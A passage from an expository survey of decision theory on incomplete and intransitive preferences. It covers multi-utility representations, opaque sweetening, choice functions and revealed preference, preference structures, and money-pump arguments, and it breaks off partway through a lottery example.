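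Preferences satisfy these conditions if and only if there is a set of utility functions such that p ≿ q holds exactly when p's expected utility is at least as high as q's for every function in the set. If the preferences are also complete, a single function is enough, and the result is ordinary expected utility. The Independence condition used here concerns mixtures of lotteries and is unrelated to Arrow's condition of a similar name.

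Suppose that the graduate can also take an office job, and that two utility functions, u and v, represent her preferences.

| Option | u | v |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 | 4 |
| Music | 4 | 10 |
| Office job | 6 | 6 |
| Coin toss between law and music | 7 | 7 |

She has no preference between any two of the three careers, because u and v rank each pair in opposite orders. But the coin toss has an expected utility of 7 under both functions, so she prefers it to the office job. More generally, she prefers a gamble between law and music to the office job whenever the probability of law is between one third and two thirds.

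The sizes of the numbers now matter. If u gave law 7 instead of 10, and v gave music 7, each function's ranking of the careers would stay the same, but the coin toss would be worth only 5.5 under both, so she would prefer the office job.

Gambles can also reveal a violation of negative transitivity. She has no strict preferences between the three careers, so her preferences between them satisfy the axiom. But she prefers the coin toss to the office job, even though she prefers neither the toss to law nor law to the office job.

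Different sets of functions can describe the same preferences. If u and v rank two lotteries the same way, so does their average, so adding the average to the set changes none of her preferences. We therefore can't infer the size of her committee from the number of functions in a set.

Strict preference can also be defined in two ways that treat borderline cases differently. If every function must score the preferred lottery higher, the preference survives any small enough change to either lottery, but if it is enough that no function scores it lower and at least one scores it higher, a tiny change can destroy the preference. For example, if the office job scored 7 under u and 6 under v, the coin toss would beat it on the second definition, but raising the first score to 7.01 would leave neither option preferred. David Schmeidler proved in 1971 that, under the usual definitions, incomplete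 preferences cannot avoid this kind of problem. On a space without breaks, such as the space of lotteries, a preference that is continuous in both its weak and its strict form must be complete if it ranks at least one option strictly above another.

Karni and Vierø start with strict preference and don't require it to be negatively transitive. They count an option f as at least as good as g if everything strictly better than f is also strictly better than g. Two options are indifferent if each is at least as good as the other. If neither is strictly preferred and they aren't indifferent, they are incomparable.

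### Several probabilities

An agent may also have gaps in her preferences because she can't settle on the probabilities. In Truman Bewley's model from the 1980s, she has a single utility function but a set of probability distributions, and she considers one prospect at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution.

Karni and Vierø measure how much of the incompleteness in a person's preferences comes from beliefs and how much from tastes. Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain is between 30 and 50 per cent. She has no preference between a bet that pays $100 if it rains and a lottery that pays $100 with any probability in that range. The width of the range, 0.2, measures the incompleteness of her beliefs about rain. Suppose also that she can't decide whether to value money by the dollar or by the square root of the dollar amount. A fair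 coin toss for $100 is then worth $50 or $25 to her, and the $25 difference measures the incompleteness of her tastes. Both kinds of incompleteness affect the bet on rain, which could be worth as little as $9 (with a 30 per cent chance and square roots) or as much as $50 (with a 50 per cent chance and dollars), so her overall incompleteness is $41. If strict preference were negatively transitive, the belief and overall measures would be zero.

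*Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (Nakamura and Yanagita 2025) compares Bewley's model with one in which an option counts as at least as good as another if it does at least as well under just one of the person's probability distributions. If the same person values money by the dollar, the expected value of the bet on rain ranges from $30 to $50, depending on the distribution. On Bewley's rule, neither the bet nor $40 for sure is at least as good as the other, so her preferences are transitive but incomplete. On the other rule, each is at least as good as the other, so she counts as indifferent. She is also indifferent between the bet and $41, although she prefers $41 to $40, so this rule gives preferences that are complete but intransitive. Apart from borderline cases, the two rules give the same strict preferences. They therefore describe the same agent in two ways, just as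 the graduate can be described as having either a gap in preferences or an intransitive indifference.

Their new results show that agents who combine both rules occupy positions in between. For example, a person might have two advisers, one who puts the chance of rain between 30 and 40 per cent and another who puts it between 50 and 60. She holds one prospect at least as good as another if at least one adviser favours it on all of that adviser's probabilities. She then holds $44 at least as good as the bet, based on the first adviser's probabilities, and the bet at least as good as $45, based on the second's. Together, these judgments seem to commit her to holding $44 at least as good as $45.

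Nakamura and Yanagita study a weak form of transitivity that forbids this kind of result, in which an uncertain prospect connects two certain ones in the wrong order. They show that satisfying it is equivalent to adding a second test, which requires every adviser to favour the prospect on at least one of her probabilities. The first adviser never values the bet at more than $40, and the second never values it at less than $50, so both judgements fail the new test, leaving the agent's preferences incomplete. Completeness is equivalent to accepting a prospect that passes either test. An agent who satisfies both conditions averages the results of the two tests, which makes the bet worth exactly $45. Her preferences may still not be fully transitive. Under the paper's other axioms, full transitivity and completeness together would leave her with a single probability distribution.

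### Opaque sweetening

In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare described a puzzle about agents who have gaps in their preferences and face uncertainty. Suppose someone tosses a coin to decide which of the graduate's two offers, from the law firm and the music school, goes in the left envelope and which goes in the right. She can't see inside, but she knows the offer in the left envelope comes with an extra $1,000 a year.

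| Coin | Left envelope | Right envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A+ | B |
| Tails | B+ | A |

It seems obvious that she should take the left envelope, because each envelope gives her an even chance of law or music and the left one adds money. But however the coin landed, she has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes. She can tell in advance that she would not prefer the left envelope if she saw the contents, so it is unclear why she should prefer it now.

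In *Take the Sugar*, Hare favours the sweetened option. That option also has the higher expected utility under every function in a set if each function assigns positive value to the raise. If the raise adds 1 to each of the numbers in the earlier table, the left envelope is worth 8 and the right one 7 under both u and v.

The opposite view relies on what Doody (2019), in *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, calls the Never Worse Principle. On this principle, if one option never does worse than another, an agent shouldn't prefer the other. However the toss lands, the graduate doesn't prefer the left envelope's contents to the right's. The right envelope therefore never does worse in this sense, so she shouldn't prefer the left one.

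A third envelope shows a drawback of this. It contains A if the coin landed heads and B if it landed tails, so the left envelope is better whichever way the coin landed. The third envelope gives her the same chances of A and B as the right one. If she holds those two envelopes equally good, and weak preference is transitive, she must prefer the left envelope to the right, which the Never Worse Principle forbids.

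She could treat the third and right envelopes differently, but the only difference between them is which side of the coin goes with which career. She could give up transitivity, which Doody argues any plausible theory must do if it keeps the Never Worse Principle for agents with incomplete preferences. He considers this a serious drawback, partly because he thinks intransitive preferences expose an agent to worse exploitation than incomplete ones. Or she could reject the principle, as Hare's answer requires. She would then accept that a preference between two gambles can be reasonable even though learning how the coin landed would remove it, whichever side came up.

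The puzzle can't arise if her preferences are negatively transitive. Since she prefers A+ to A, she would have to prefer A+ to B or B to A. In the first case, she prefers what is in the left envelope if the coin landed heads. In the second case, she also prefers B+ to A, so she prefers what is in the left envelope if the coin landed tails.

### Independence against Negative Dominance

A different problem is that the graduate prefers the coin toss between law and music to the office job, even though she prefers neither law nor music to the office job. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes a principle that rules out such preferences.

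Negative Dominance: if f ≻ g, then some possible outcome of f is strictly preferred to some possible outcome of g.

When preferences are complete, the principle requires only that if every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f, then g is at least as good as f. Hardly anyone would deny this. Lederman thinks the principle is just as plausible when preferences are incomplete, because an agent ends up with one of a lottery's outcomes, not the lottery itself.

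Negative Dominance is weaker than the reasoning against the sweetened envelope. It lets the graduate prefer the left envelope because she prefers A+, a possible outcome of the left one, to A, a possible outcome of the right one, even though the two outcomes never occur on the same side of the coin. Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti's Vague Sure Thing principle is stronger and forbids the preference. Under this principle, if f₁ is incomparable with g₁ and f₂ with g₂, then a mixture of f₁ and f₂ is incomparable with the same mixture of g₁ and g₂.

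Lederman's example is a consumer who gains or loses apples and oranges, with each change written as (apples, oranges). She prefers (1, 1) to no change, (0, 0), but can't compare (0, 0) with (4, −2) or (−2, 4). A fair coin toss between those two trades gives her an average gain of one apple and one orange. If she values the toss at its average, she prefers it to no change, which violates Negative Dominance because she prefers neither trade to no change.

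This might only show that averages are a bad way to value such gambles, since they ignore which amounts occur together. A toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2) has the same average, and she might reasonably prefer it to no change without also preferring the first toss to no change. But Lederman shows that the conflict arises even on much weaker assumptions. The following four assumptions can't all be true.

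1. She holds one change at least as good as another exactly when it gives her at least as many apples and at least as many oranges.
2. If only one fruit varies in a lottery, she is indifferent between the lottery and its average.
3. Her preferences satisfy Independence.
4. Her preferences satisfy Negative Dominance.

The proof starts with two fair tosses, one between (4, 0) and (−4, 0), the other between (0, 4) and (0, −4). By the second assumption, each toss is as good as no change. By Independence, a lottery that gives each of the four changes a probability of one quarter is also as good as no change. Replacing (−4, 0) with (−4, 4) and (0, −4) with (4, −4) improves two of the changes. By the first assumption and Independence, the resulting lottery is better than no change.

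The improved lottery's outcomes are (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4), and we can pair them differently. A toss between (0, 4) and (−4, 4) varies only the apples, so it is as good as its average, (−2, 4). A toss between (4, 0) and (4, −4) varies only the oranges, so it is as good as (4, −2). By Independence again, the improved lottery is as good as a toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). That toss must then be better than no change, yet she prefers neither of these trades to no change, which violates Negative Dominance.

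The first assumption is stronger than the proof needs. It implies that no number of extra apples could make up for losing an orange, but the proof uses only the fact that she can't compare (−2, 4) or (4, −2) with no change. That is also true of someone who would give up one fruit for five or more of the other but has no view about less generous trades. The second assumption is also stronger than necessary. Lederman shows that she can be averse to risk, or value each extra apple less than the last, as long as each lottery over one fruit is as good as some definite amount of it, and a further version weakens this condition too.

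Another way to avoid the conflict is to restrict which options can be incomparable. The conflict arises only when she can't compare either of two trades with (0, 0) but can compare a mixture of them with it. It wouldn't arise if every average of two such trades were also incomparable with (0, 0). But Lederman points out that if an agent treats apples and oranges alike and can't compare (4, −2) with (0, 0), she can't compare (−2, 4) with (0, 0) either. The average of these two trades is (1, 1), which is clearly a gain.

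She must then reject either Independence or Negative Dominance, unless she gives up the gaps in her preferences. Lederman develops a theory that rejects Independence, keeps a weaker form of it, and satisfies Negative Dominance. He proves that the theory is consistent and that it still implies a preference for the sweetened envelope. However, a set of expected utilities cannot represent the theory's preferences, because every such representation implies Independence.

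Keeping Independence has some appeal on the committee interpretation. Before the toss between law and music, both members of the graduate's committee expect to do better than they would with the office job, so neither has a reason to veto the toss. Afterwards, one of them would rather have the office job, but the other would veto switching to it. Negative Dominance rules out preferring a gamble that every member supports, because they will disagree about the result. But if u and v are only her own unsettled ways of valuing careers, there are no members to agree on the toss, and it is harder to see what she gains by leaving the office job for a career she doesn't prefer to it.

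## How agents with each kind of preference choose from menus

The graduate has no preference between a career in law (A) and one in music (B). If she is offered both and must accept one, her preferences don't determine which she takes. They can only determine which options she might choose from a menu, the set of options on offer. A choice function C lists these options, which we can call choosable, for each menu. We can derive a choice function from preferences in two natural ways.

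- Maximal choice: an option is choosable if she strictly prefers nothing on the menu to it.
- Greatest choice: an option is choosable if she holds it to be at least as good as everything on the menu.

In *Consistency, Choice and Rationality* (2009), Bossert and Suzumura treat both maximal and greatest choice as accounts of purposive behaviour. Border calls maximal choice "motivated" and greatest choice "rational", but he regrets the second name because such choices can be far from sensible. For example, someone with a great fear of odd numbers might prefer $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1, and his choices would still be rational in the technical sense.

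A greatest option is always maximal, since no one who considers x at least as good as y strictly prefers y to x. The converse requires weak preference to be complete. If the agent doesn't consider x at least as good as y, then by completeness she considers y at least as good as x. She therefore strictly prefers y to x, so x is not maximal. Border states that the two rules coincide when weak preference is complete and transitive, but this proof doesn't use transitivity.

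For the graduate, both A and B are maximal and neither is greatest, because she makes no judgement about how they compare. Greatest choice therefore leaves her with nothing to choose. If weak preference is transitive, the two rules can differ only when a menu has no greatest option. Suppose a menu has a greatest option g and a maximal option x. The agent holds g to be at least as good as x but doesn't strictly prefer it, so she also holds x to be at least as good as g. By transitivity, she holds x to be at least as good as everything else on the menu, so x is also greatest.

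The two rules are the same if x ≿ y is defined as "not y ≻ x".

Maximal choice can also leave an agent with no option to choose, but on a finite menu this happens only if her preferences contain a cycle. If no option is maximal, we can start with any option and keep moving to one she prefers to the last. Because the menu is finite, we eventually return to an option we have already visited.

### Comparing choices from different menus

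Four conditions describe how an agent's choices from one menu should fit with her choices from another.

- Alpha: if x is choosable from a menu, it is choosable from any smaller menu that contains it. The tallest pupil in a school is also the tallest in her class.
- Beta: if x and y are both choosable from a menu, then on any larger menu either both are choosable or neither is. If two pupils tie for tallest in their class and one of them is the tallest in the school, so is the other.
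- The weak axiom of revealed preference: if x is choosable from some menu that contains y, then x is choosable from every menu that contains x and from which y is choosable.
- Path independence: for any menus S and T, C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ T). Suppose a company first narrows down its internal applicants and then compares the survivors with the external ones. It should end up with the same people as if it had compared everyone at once.

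Alpha and beta are usually credited to the economist Amartya Sen, but Border notes that John Nash and Herman Chernoff had already proposed alpha. Nash called it "independence of irrelevant alternatives". Alpha concerns one agent's choices from different menus, unlike Arrow's condition of the same name, which concerns a committee and its members' rankings.

Maximal choice satisfies alpha whatever the agent's preferences are, because removing options from a menu can't add one that she prefers to a chosen option. Whether it satisfies the other three conditions depends on her preferences. The table gives one example from each of the four classes of preference over three options.

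| Class | From {a, b} | From {b, c} | From {a, c} | From {a, b, c} | Violates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak order: a ≻ b, a ≻ c | a | b or c | a | a | None |
| Lone preference: a ≻ b | a | b or c | a or c | a or c | Beta, weak axiom |
| Broken chain: a ≻ b, b ≻ c | a | b | a or c | a | Beta, weak axiom, path independence |
| Cycle: a ≻ b, b ≻ c, c ≻ a | a | b | c | Nothing | Path independence |

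Weak orders satisfy beta because two options that are choosable from the same menu must be on the same level, and options on the same level compare the same way with every other option. Beta fails when the only preference is for a over b. Both b and c are then choosable from {b, c}, but adding a rules out b while c remains choosable. Likewise, the graduate might take either A or B, but if the law firm also offers A with a raise (A+), she would no longer take A, though she might still take B.

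If preferences have no cycles, beta holds exactly when negative transitivity does. Suppose negative transitivity fails, so an agent prefers x to y but prefers neither x to z nor z to y. If she doesn't prefer y to z either, then y and z are both choosable from {y, z}, and adding x rules out only y. If she does prefer y to z, then x and z are both choosable from {x, z} because there are no cycles, and adding y rules out only z.

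The graduate seems to have no reason to obey beta. The condition is compelling for ties, because if law and music were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. But both are choosable for her only because she prefers neither, and that is no reason to expect A+ to rule out both.

Path independence is less demanding and holds on finite menus whenever strict preference is transitive. If the agent drops x while narrowing down S, she prefers something in S to x, and by transitivity she prefers some maximal member of S to x. That member remains available, and she prefers it to everything she finds worse than x, so dropping x early does not change her final choice.

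Arrow gave path independence as a reason for requiring transitivity. In a passage that Bossert and Suzumura quote, he wrote that if preferences are transitive, the route an agent takes through the options won't affect where she ends up. But a relation with only one strict preference, say x over y among the options x, y and z, satisfies path independence and still violates negative transitivity. So path independence is a reason to accept transitive strict preference, but not transitive indifference. Path independence also assumes that the agent keeps every choosable option at each stage. If she keeps only one, what she ends up with can depend on the order of the offers, which matters for whether others can exploit her.

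With a broken chain, where an agent prefers a to b and b to c but not a to c, even the set of choosable options depends on the order in which she considers them. If she considers all three together, only a is choosable. If she first narrows {a, b} down to a and then considers {a, c}, she might end up with c, because she has already eliminated b, the only option she prefers to c.

The cycle satisfies alpha, beta and the weak axiom only because no option is choosable from the full menu. If she has to take an option from that menu, she violates alpha. Whatever she takes, she prefers another option to it, and she wouldn't take it from a menu containing just those two.

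### From choices back to preferences

An observer must infer preferences from choices. Suppose the observer knows which options are choosable from every finite menu, and each menu has at least one. Arrow proved in 1959 that the choices then satisfy the weak axiom if and only if there is a complete and transitive weak preference under which the choosable options in each menu are exactly the greatest ones. Under the same assumptions, the axiom is equivalent to alpha and beta together, a relationship Sen studied in 1971.

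To see why alpha and beta are sufficient, let x ≿ y mean that x is choosable from {x, y}. This relation is complete because at least one option is choosable from every menu. To show that it is also transitive, suppose x ≿ y and y ≿ z, and consider the menu {x, y, z}.

- If z is choosable from it, then by alpha z is choosable from {y, z}. So is y, and by beta y is choosable from the full menu.
- If y is choosable from the full menu, the same argument with {x, y} shows that x is too.

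So x is choosable from the full menu in every case. By alpha it is choosable from {x, z}, which means x ≿ z. A similar argument shows that the choosable options on larger menus are the greatest ones. If x is choosable, alpha implies that x ≿ y for every y on the menu. Conversely, if x is greatest and y is choosable, both are choosable from {x, y}, so x is choosable from the whole menu by beta.

The proof needs only the menus of two and three options, along with whichever larger menus the observer wants to explain. With ten options there are 1,023 menus, but only 165 of them have two or three options. With fewer menus, choices can satisfy alpha and beta even though no transitive preference could produce them. In an example from Dean (2015), *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, an observer sees only choices from pairs, and the agent takes a over b, b over c, and c over a. These choices satisfy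 alpha and beta trivially, because no menu contains another and no menu has two choosable options.

Shopping records have a similar problem, since shoppers choose from all the bundles they can afford, not from pairs and triples. Paul Samuelson introduced the weak axiom in 1938 for consumers who buy one bundle at each combination of prices and income. According to Bossert and Suzumura, Hugh Rose showed in 1958 that the axiom makes consumers' revealed preferences transitive if there are only two goods, but David Gale showed in 1960 that it doesn't guarantee this if there are more.

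A stronger condition works for any collection of menus. Suppose a chain of options runs from x to y, and the agent has chosen each option in the chain from a menu that contained the next. Then whenever y is choosable from a menu that contains x, x must be choosable too. Dean's cycle violates this condition because the choices of a over b and b over c form a chain from a to c, but the agent chooses c over a.

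In 1973 the economist Charles Plott investigated path independence as an alternative to the weak axiom. Path independence doesn't guarantee that choices come from a preference relation. In an example of Border's, both options are choosable from every pair, but only x and y are choosable from {x, y, z}. These choices are path independent because choosing from any pair first eliminates nothing. But if the agent chose maximal options, the choices from pairs would mean that the agent prefers neither x nor y to z, so z would also be choosable from {x, y, z}.

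One more condition excludes this case. It requires that an option choosable against each of the others in pairs also be choosable from the whole menu. If the observer knows the choices from all finite menus, path independence and this condition both hold exactly when the agent chooses maximal options under a transitive strict preference. To see that the conditions imply such a preference, note first that path independence implies alpha, and that alpha and the extra condition together make the choosable options the maximal ones. For transitivity, suppose the agent takes only x from {x, y} and only y from {y, z}. If she starts with {y, z}, she drops z and then takes x over y, so only x is choosable from {x, y, z}. If she starts with {x, y}, she drops y and then chooses from {x, z}. By path independence she must again take only x, so she prefers x to z.

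### Indifference or indecision

These theorems assume that an observer knows every option the agent would be willing to choose from each menu, but usually the observer sees only the one she takes. Dean points out that any record of such choices fits an agent who is indifferent between everything, because whatever she takes is then one of the best options available. We could assume that agents are never indifferent, but then someone who sometimes takes a red-handled screwdriver and sometimes an otherwise identical blue-handled one would count as irrational.

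Even if we know all the options that are choosable for her, we don't know why they are. If two options are both choosable, she may find them equally good, like two ten-pound notes. She may have a preferential gap, like the graduate. Or the difference may be too small for her to notice, as with the coffee drinker's 7 and 8 grams of sugar. Danan (2005), in *Towards a Positive Economic Theory of Indecisiveness*, explains that choices from pairs reveal weak preference directly if we assume completeness. Without that assumption, choosing x from {x, y} doesn't show that she considers x at least as good as y, because she may be undecided but have to choose.

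Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness?* that an observer can sometimes tell these cases apart by looking at the agent's choices from other menus. If she is indifferent between x and y, replacing one with the other should not affect her choices. But the graduate would take only A+ from {A+, A}, while she might take either option from {A+, B}. So she isn't indifferent between A and B, even though she might take either when only those two are on offer.

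To allow for such agents, Eliaz and Ok weaken the weak axiom to what they call the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority. Suppose x is on menu A. Under the original axiom, x must be choosable from A if it is choosable from another menu that contains at least one option choosable from A. Under the weaker axiom, x must be choosable from A if every option choosable from A is on some menu from which x is choosable.

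Changing "at least one" to "every" allows lone preferences. Both a and c are choosable from {a, b, c}, and b is choosable from {b, c}, so the original axiom requires b to be choosable from {a, b, c}. The weaker axiom doesn't, because b is never choosable when a is available. Broken chains violate even the weaker axiom. With a broken chain, only a is choosable from {a, b, c}, but c is choosable from {a, c}, so the weaker axiom requires c to be choosable from {a, b, c} too.

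Lombardi (2007), in *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority*, connects the weaker axiom with two requirements: the agent prefers nothing on the menu to an option she chooses, and for every option she rejects, she chooses another that she prefers to it. The agent with the broken chain meets the first requirement but not the second, because she rejects c on account of b, which she also rejects.

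Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, apply the substitution test to repeated choices, counting an option as choosable if the agent takes it with any positive probability. If the choosable options are always the maximal ones under a transitive preference, the test divides the pairs between which she has no strict preference into indifference and indecision in exactly one way. But they warn that passing the test does not prove a motive. Someone who takes x over y 99 per cent of the time counts as having no preference between them, though it is more natural to think that she prefers x and occasionally makes a mistake.

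The test has two other limitations. Like the simple test based on strict preferences, it classifies gaps as ties when the options compare the same way with everything else, as Cork, Ayr and Bruges do for the person with no view about them. It also doesn't separate gaps from thresholds. Because the coffee drinker prefers 9 grams to 7 but not to 8, the 7-gram and 8-gram cups aren't interchangeable, so the test classifies her as indecisive between them even though she just can't taste the difference. To rule out a threshold, the observer could improve both options, as with the graduate's A+ and B+.

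### Easy comparisons and hard ones

Some agents' choices form a cycle even though their clear judgements don't. *Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) describes such an agent with two relations. The first, ≿, covers the comparisons she finds easy. It is reflexive and transitive but may be incomplete. The second, R, records her choices from pairs, where x R y means that she at least sometimes chooses x over y. It is complete because she always chooses one of the two, but it may be intransitive. The two relations form a preference structure if they satisfy two conditions that link them.

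- If x ≿ y, then x R y, and if x ≻ y, she never takes y over x.
- If x R y and y ≿ z, then x R z. Likewise, if x ≿ y and y R z, then x R z.

The shopper who compares baskets of rice and oil illustrates the second condition. She easily sees that (10, 10) is better than (9, 9). If she sometimes takes (15, 6) over (10, 10), she must also sometimes take (15, 6) over (9, 9). If she always took (9, 9) instead, no preference structure could include her ranking of (10, 10) above (9, 9).

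For the same reason, none of the preferences in a three-option cycle can be easy. Suppose she always takes a over b, b over c, and c over a. If the first comparison were easy, the condition would require her to take c over b at least some of the time, because she takes c over a. But she always takes b over c. Neither preference in a broken chain can be easy either.

Nishimura and Ok assume that the agent chooses from a menu in two steps. First, she eliminates every option that is clearly worse than another on the menu. She then chooses from the top cycle of the remaining options, which is the smallest non-empty group whose members she would always take over any remaining option outside it. On a finite menu there is exactly one smallest group, because the full set of remaining options qualifies, and of any two groups that qualify, one contains the other. Otherwise, each would have a member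 that the other lacked, and she would always take each of those two options over the other, which is impossible.

The top cycle is also the set of options that lead to every other option by a chain of R. In a cycle of three, each option leads to the other two, so all three are choosable. The agent therefore always has something to choose, but she violates alpha, since b is choosable from {a, b, c} and not from {a, b}.

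The first step matters because a top cycle can include options that are clearly worse than others. The earlier example of the person who goes by a majority of three criteria shows this if we add a fourth option, d, that ranks immediately below a on each criterion.

| Place | First criterion | Second criterion | Third criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | b | c |
| Second | d | c | a |
| Third | b | a | d |
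| Fourth | c | d | b |

By majority, d beats b, b beats c, c beats a, and a beats d, so the top cycle contains all four options. But a is better than d on every criterion. If unanimous comparisons are the easy ones, the first step eliminates d, and the top cycle of the remaining options is a, b and c.

The top cycle comes from the study of voting. According to *On Locally Rationalizable Social Choice Functions* (2022), several people invented it independently, and it is also known as the Good set, the Smith set and GETCHA. Georges Bordes arrived at it in 1976 while looking for a way around Arrow's theorem. He thought that choices from large menus should depend positively on choices from pairs, and he kept a strong form of beta while giving up alpha. Under maximal choice, the graduate instead keeps alpha and gives up beta.

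Preference structures include several simpler models as special cases. If an agent might take either option whenever a comparison is hard, the two steps reduce to maximal choice. If the easy comparisons are also those in which utilities differ by more than a fixed threshold, she may choose any option whose utility is within the threshold of the best. From cups with 7, 8 and 9 grams of sugar, the coffee drinker would take 8 or 9. An agent might instead ask for advice about hard comparisons. If the graduate's adviser prefers music to either legal career, the graduate eliminates A from {A+, A, B} herself and then takes B on the adviser's recommendation.

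The model still excludes some behaviour, because if x is choosable from {x, y}, adding a third option can't make y the only choosable one. Maximal choice with a broken chain violates this, since c is choosable from {a, c} but only a is choosable once b is available. Nishimura and Ok's top-cycle rule makes all three choosable, which seems too permissive because nothing beats a and the agent always takes b over c. They acknowledge that nothing shows in advance that the top cycle is the right rule, and that other rules from voting theory could replace it.

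An observer who knows what an agent chooses can recover R from her choices between pairs of options, but cannot always recover ≿. For example, an agent who might choose any option from any menu could find all the options equally good or find every comparison hard. Nishimura and Ok show that, under mild conditions, there is a largest preference structure that fits the choices, with as many easy comparisons as the choices allow. In this structure, x is clearly better than y if the agent never chooses y from a menu that contains x, and the two are equally good if they are interchangeable on every menu.

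If only one option is choosable from each menu, the model reduces to the standard one. R must be a ranking without ties, because a pair from which the agent might choose either option would give two choosable options, and a cycle of three would give three. She therefore always chooses the highest-ranked option. An agent who settles hard comparisons by a fixed rule, and never leaves more than one option choosable, fits the model only if her choices match those of someone with complete preferences.

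## Whether violating the axioms makes an agent exploitable

An agent who chooses sensibly from every menu can still do badly over a series of menus. A money pump is a series of offers, known to the agent in advance, in which she follows her preferences and ends up paying for something she could have kept for free. Defenders of the axioms use money pumps to argue that violating the axioms is irrational. The argument is strongest against agents whose strict preferences form a cycle, because such an agent can prefer every trade in the pump. If an agent violates negative transitivity without having cyclic preferences, the pump works only if she also trades, or fears that she will, when she has no preference.

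### Cycles

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first example of a money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), Gustafsson retells it with a corrupt dean who can give a new professor any of three contracts.

| Contract | Post | Salary |
|---|---|---|
| a | Full professor | $5,000 |
| b | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| c | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

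The professor prefers a to b and b to c, because each step up in rank costs him only $500. But he prefers c to a, because $1,000 is a lot to give up. The dean charges him $20 to swap a for c, $20 to swap c for b, and $20 to swap b for a. The professor now has a again and $60 less, although he preferred each trade to keeping what he had.

Violating asymmetry would make an agent even easier to exploit. Someone who preferred tea to coffee and coffee to tea would pay to swap in either direction, as often as anyone asked. Gustafsson defines strict preference so that such preferences are impossible, and adds that it is hard to grasp what they would be like.

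The professor can escape the dean's first scheme by thinking ahead. Suppose for simplicity that the dean charges only for the last trade, and let a− be contract a minus $20. The professor prefers a− to b, so if he ever holds b he will swap it for a−. Swapping c for b would therefore leave him with a−, and he doesn't want to trade c for that. So he makes the first trade, refuses the second and pays nothing.

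Gustafsson accepts this objection and changes the offers. His preferred pump comes from *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020). The professor again holds a and knows that the dean will make up to three offers, stopping as soon as the professor accepts one.

1. Pay $20 and keep a.
2. Swap a for b.
3. Swap a for c.

If he reached the third offer, he would accept it, because he prefers c to a. So at the second offer he is in effect choosing between b and c, and he would take b. At the first he is likewise choosing between a− and b, and he takes a−. He has paid $20 for a contract that he could have kept by refusing all three offers.

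An older pump also worked against an agent with foresight, but it repeated offers that the professor had refused, and the recommended choices led to further choices. To reason backwards through it, he had to make the strange assumption that he would choose rationally even after choosing irrationally. In the newer pump, every recommended choice ends the series. Suppose he could reach the third offer without having chosen irrationally. He could then count on taking c there, so refusing b at the second offer would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning, one step earlier, shows that he can't rationally refuse the first offer.

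The dean can also raise the price. Suppose the professor would rank the contracts the same way if each cost him another $20. The dean then makes three new offers before the old ones: a less $40, b less $20 and c less $20. The professor would take c less $20 over a less $20, b less $20 over c less $20, and a less $40 over b less $20. Each new round costs him another $20, and Gustafsson describes a version in which the loss exceeds $1,000,000.

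These pumps assume that the professor keeps the same preferences throughout and will pay something for an option he prefers. They also assume what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from it. Several defences of cyclic preferences target the last assumption.

The professor could resolve at the start to refuse every offer, but at the third offer he would have to turn down c in favor of a, against his preference. If he changed that preference to fit the plan, his preferences would no longer be cyclic, which is what the argument recommends. Or he might say that he minds being exploited, so that "a less $20, when I could have kept a" is worse for him than "a less $20". Gustafsson replies that if agents can draw any such distinction, no series of choices violates any axiom. He also thinks it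 irrational to care for its own sake about having been exploited, because a lost chance to keep a for free is a sunk cost.

Arif Ahmed has proposed a subtler defence, in which the agent avoids any step that could lead to an outcome he would reject if he chose once from everything available. The professor would reject a− in such a choice, because a beats both a− and everything that a− beats, so he refuses to pay. Gustafsson replies with a case in which the professor holds a lottery ticket that gives him a, b or c with equal chances, and can pay $20 to be left alone. If he refuses, the dean will wait for the draw and then offer him, for $40, the contract he prefers to the one he drew. The professor knows he will accept, so refusing gives him the same chances of the same contracts at twice the price. Ahmed's rule can't help, because the professor would reject both prospects in favour of the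 original ticket.

An agent is unlikely to meet such a dean, and Gustafsson doesn't claim otherwise. He assumes that rationality can't depend on luck, so preferences that would force an agent into an irrational choice in some possible situation are irrational in every situation.

A different worry is that anyone can be exploited by an endless series of offers. Suppose an exploiter gives an agent more money each time she accepts and lets her stop whenever she likes, but takes all the money back and charges a fee if she never stops. It seems that someone who just prefers more money to less should accept every offer and so lose money. Gustafsson answers that foresight protects her. If she were going to accept all the later offers, accepting the first would lead to the loss, so she should refuse it. It therefore can't be true that she ought to accept them all. Foresight doesn't protect the professor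 in this way.

### Turning other violations into cycles

The coffee drinker's preferences contain no cycle. She prefers 9 grams of sugar to 7, but has no preference between 8 grams and either, because she can't taste a difference of one gram. Small charges can create a cycle, though. Suppose the 9-gram cup costs two cents, the 8-gram cup costs one, and the 7-gram cup is free. She prefers the 9-gram cup to the 7-gram cup if the extra sweetness is worth two cents to her. She also prefers the 7-gram cup to the 8-gram cup, and the 8-gram cup to the 9-gram cup, because in each case the cheaper cup tastes the same. The dean's three offers would now work on her, provided she would pay three cents for the 9-gram cup rather than take the free one.

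Gustafsson uses this method against any agent whose indifference is not transitive. The method assumes that if an agent is indifferent between two options, adding any charge to one, however small, makes her prefer the other. He admits that this assumption is a special case of transitivity, so the argument partly assumes what it sets out to prove. The coffee drinker could deny the assumption, perhaps because her threshold applies to the whole bargain, so that one cent matters to her no more than one gram. Gustafsson replies that her indifference then survives small changes just as a preferential gap does, and that the money pumps against gaps will work on her too.

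His other method, which he published in 2010, uses lotteries instead of charges. Someone rolls a die, and each ticket entitles the coffee drinker to a cup with this many grams of sugar:

| Ticket | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Second | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Third | 8 | 9 | 7 |

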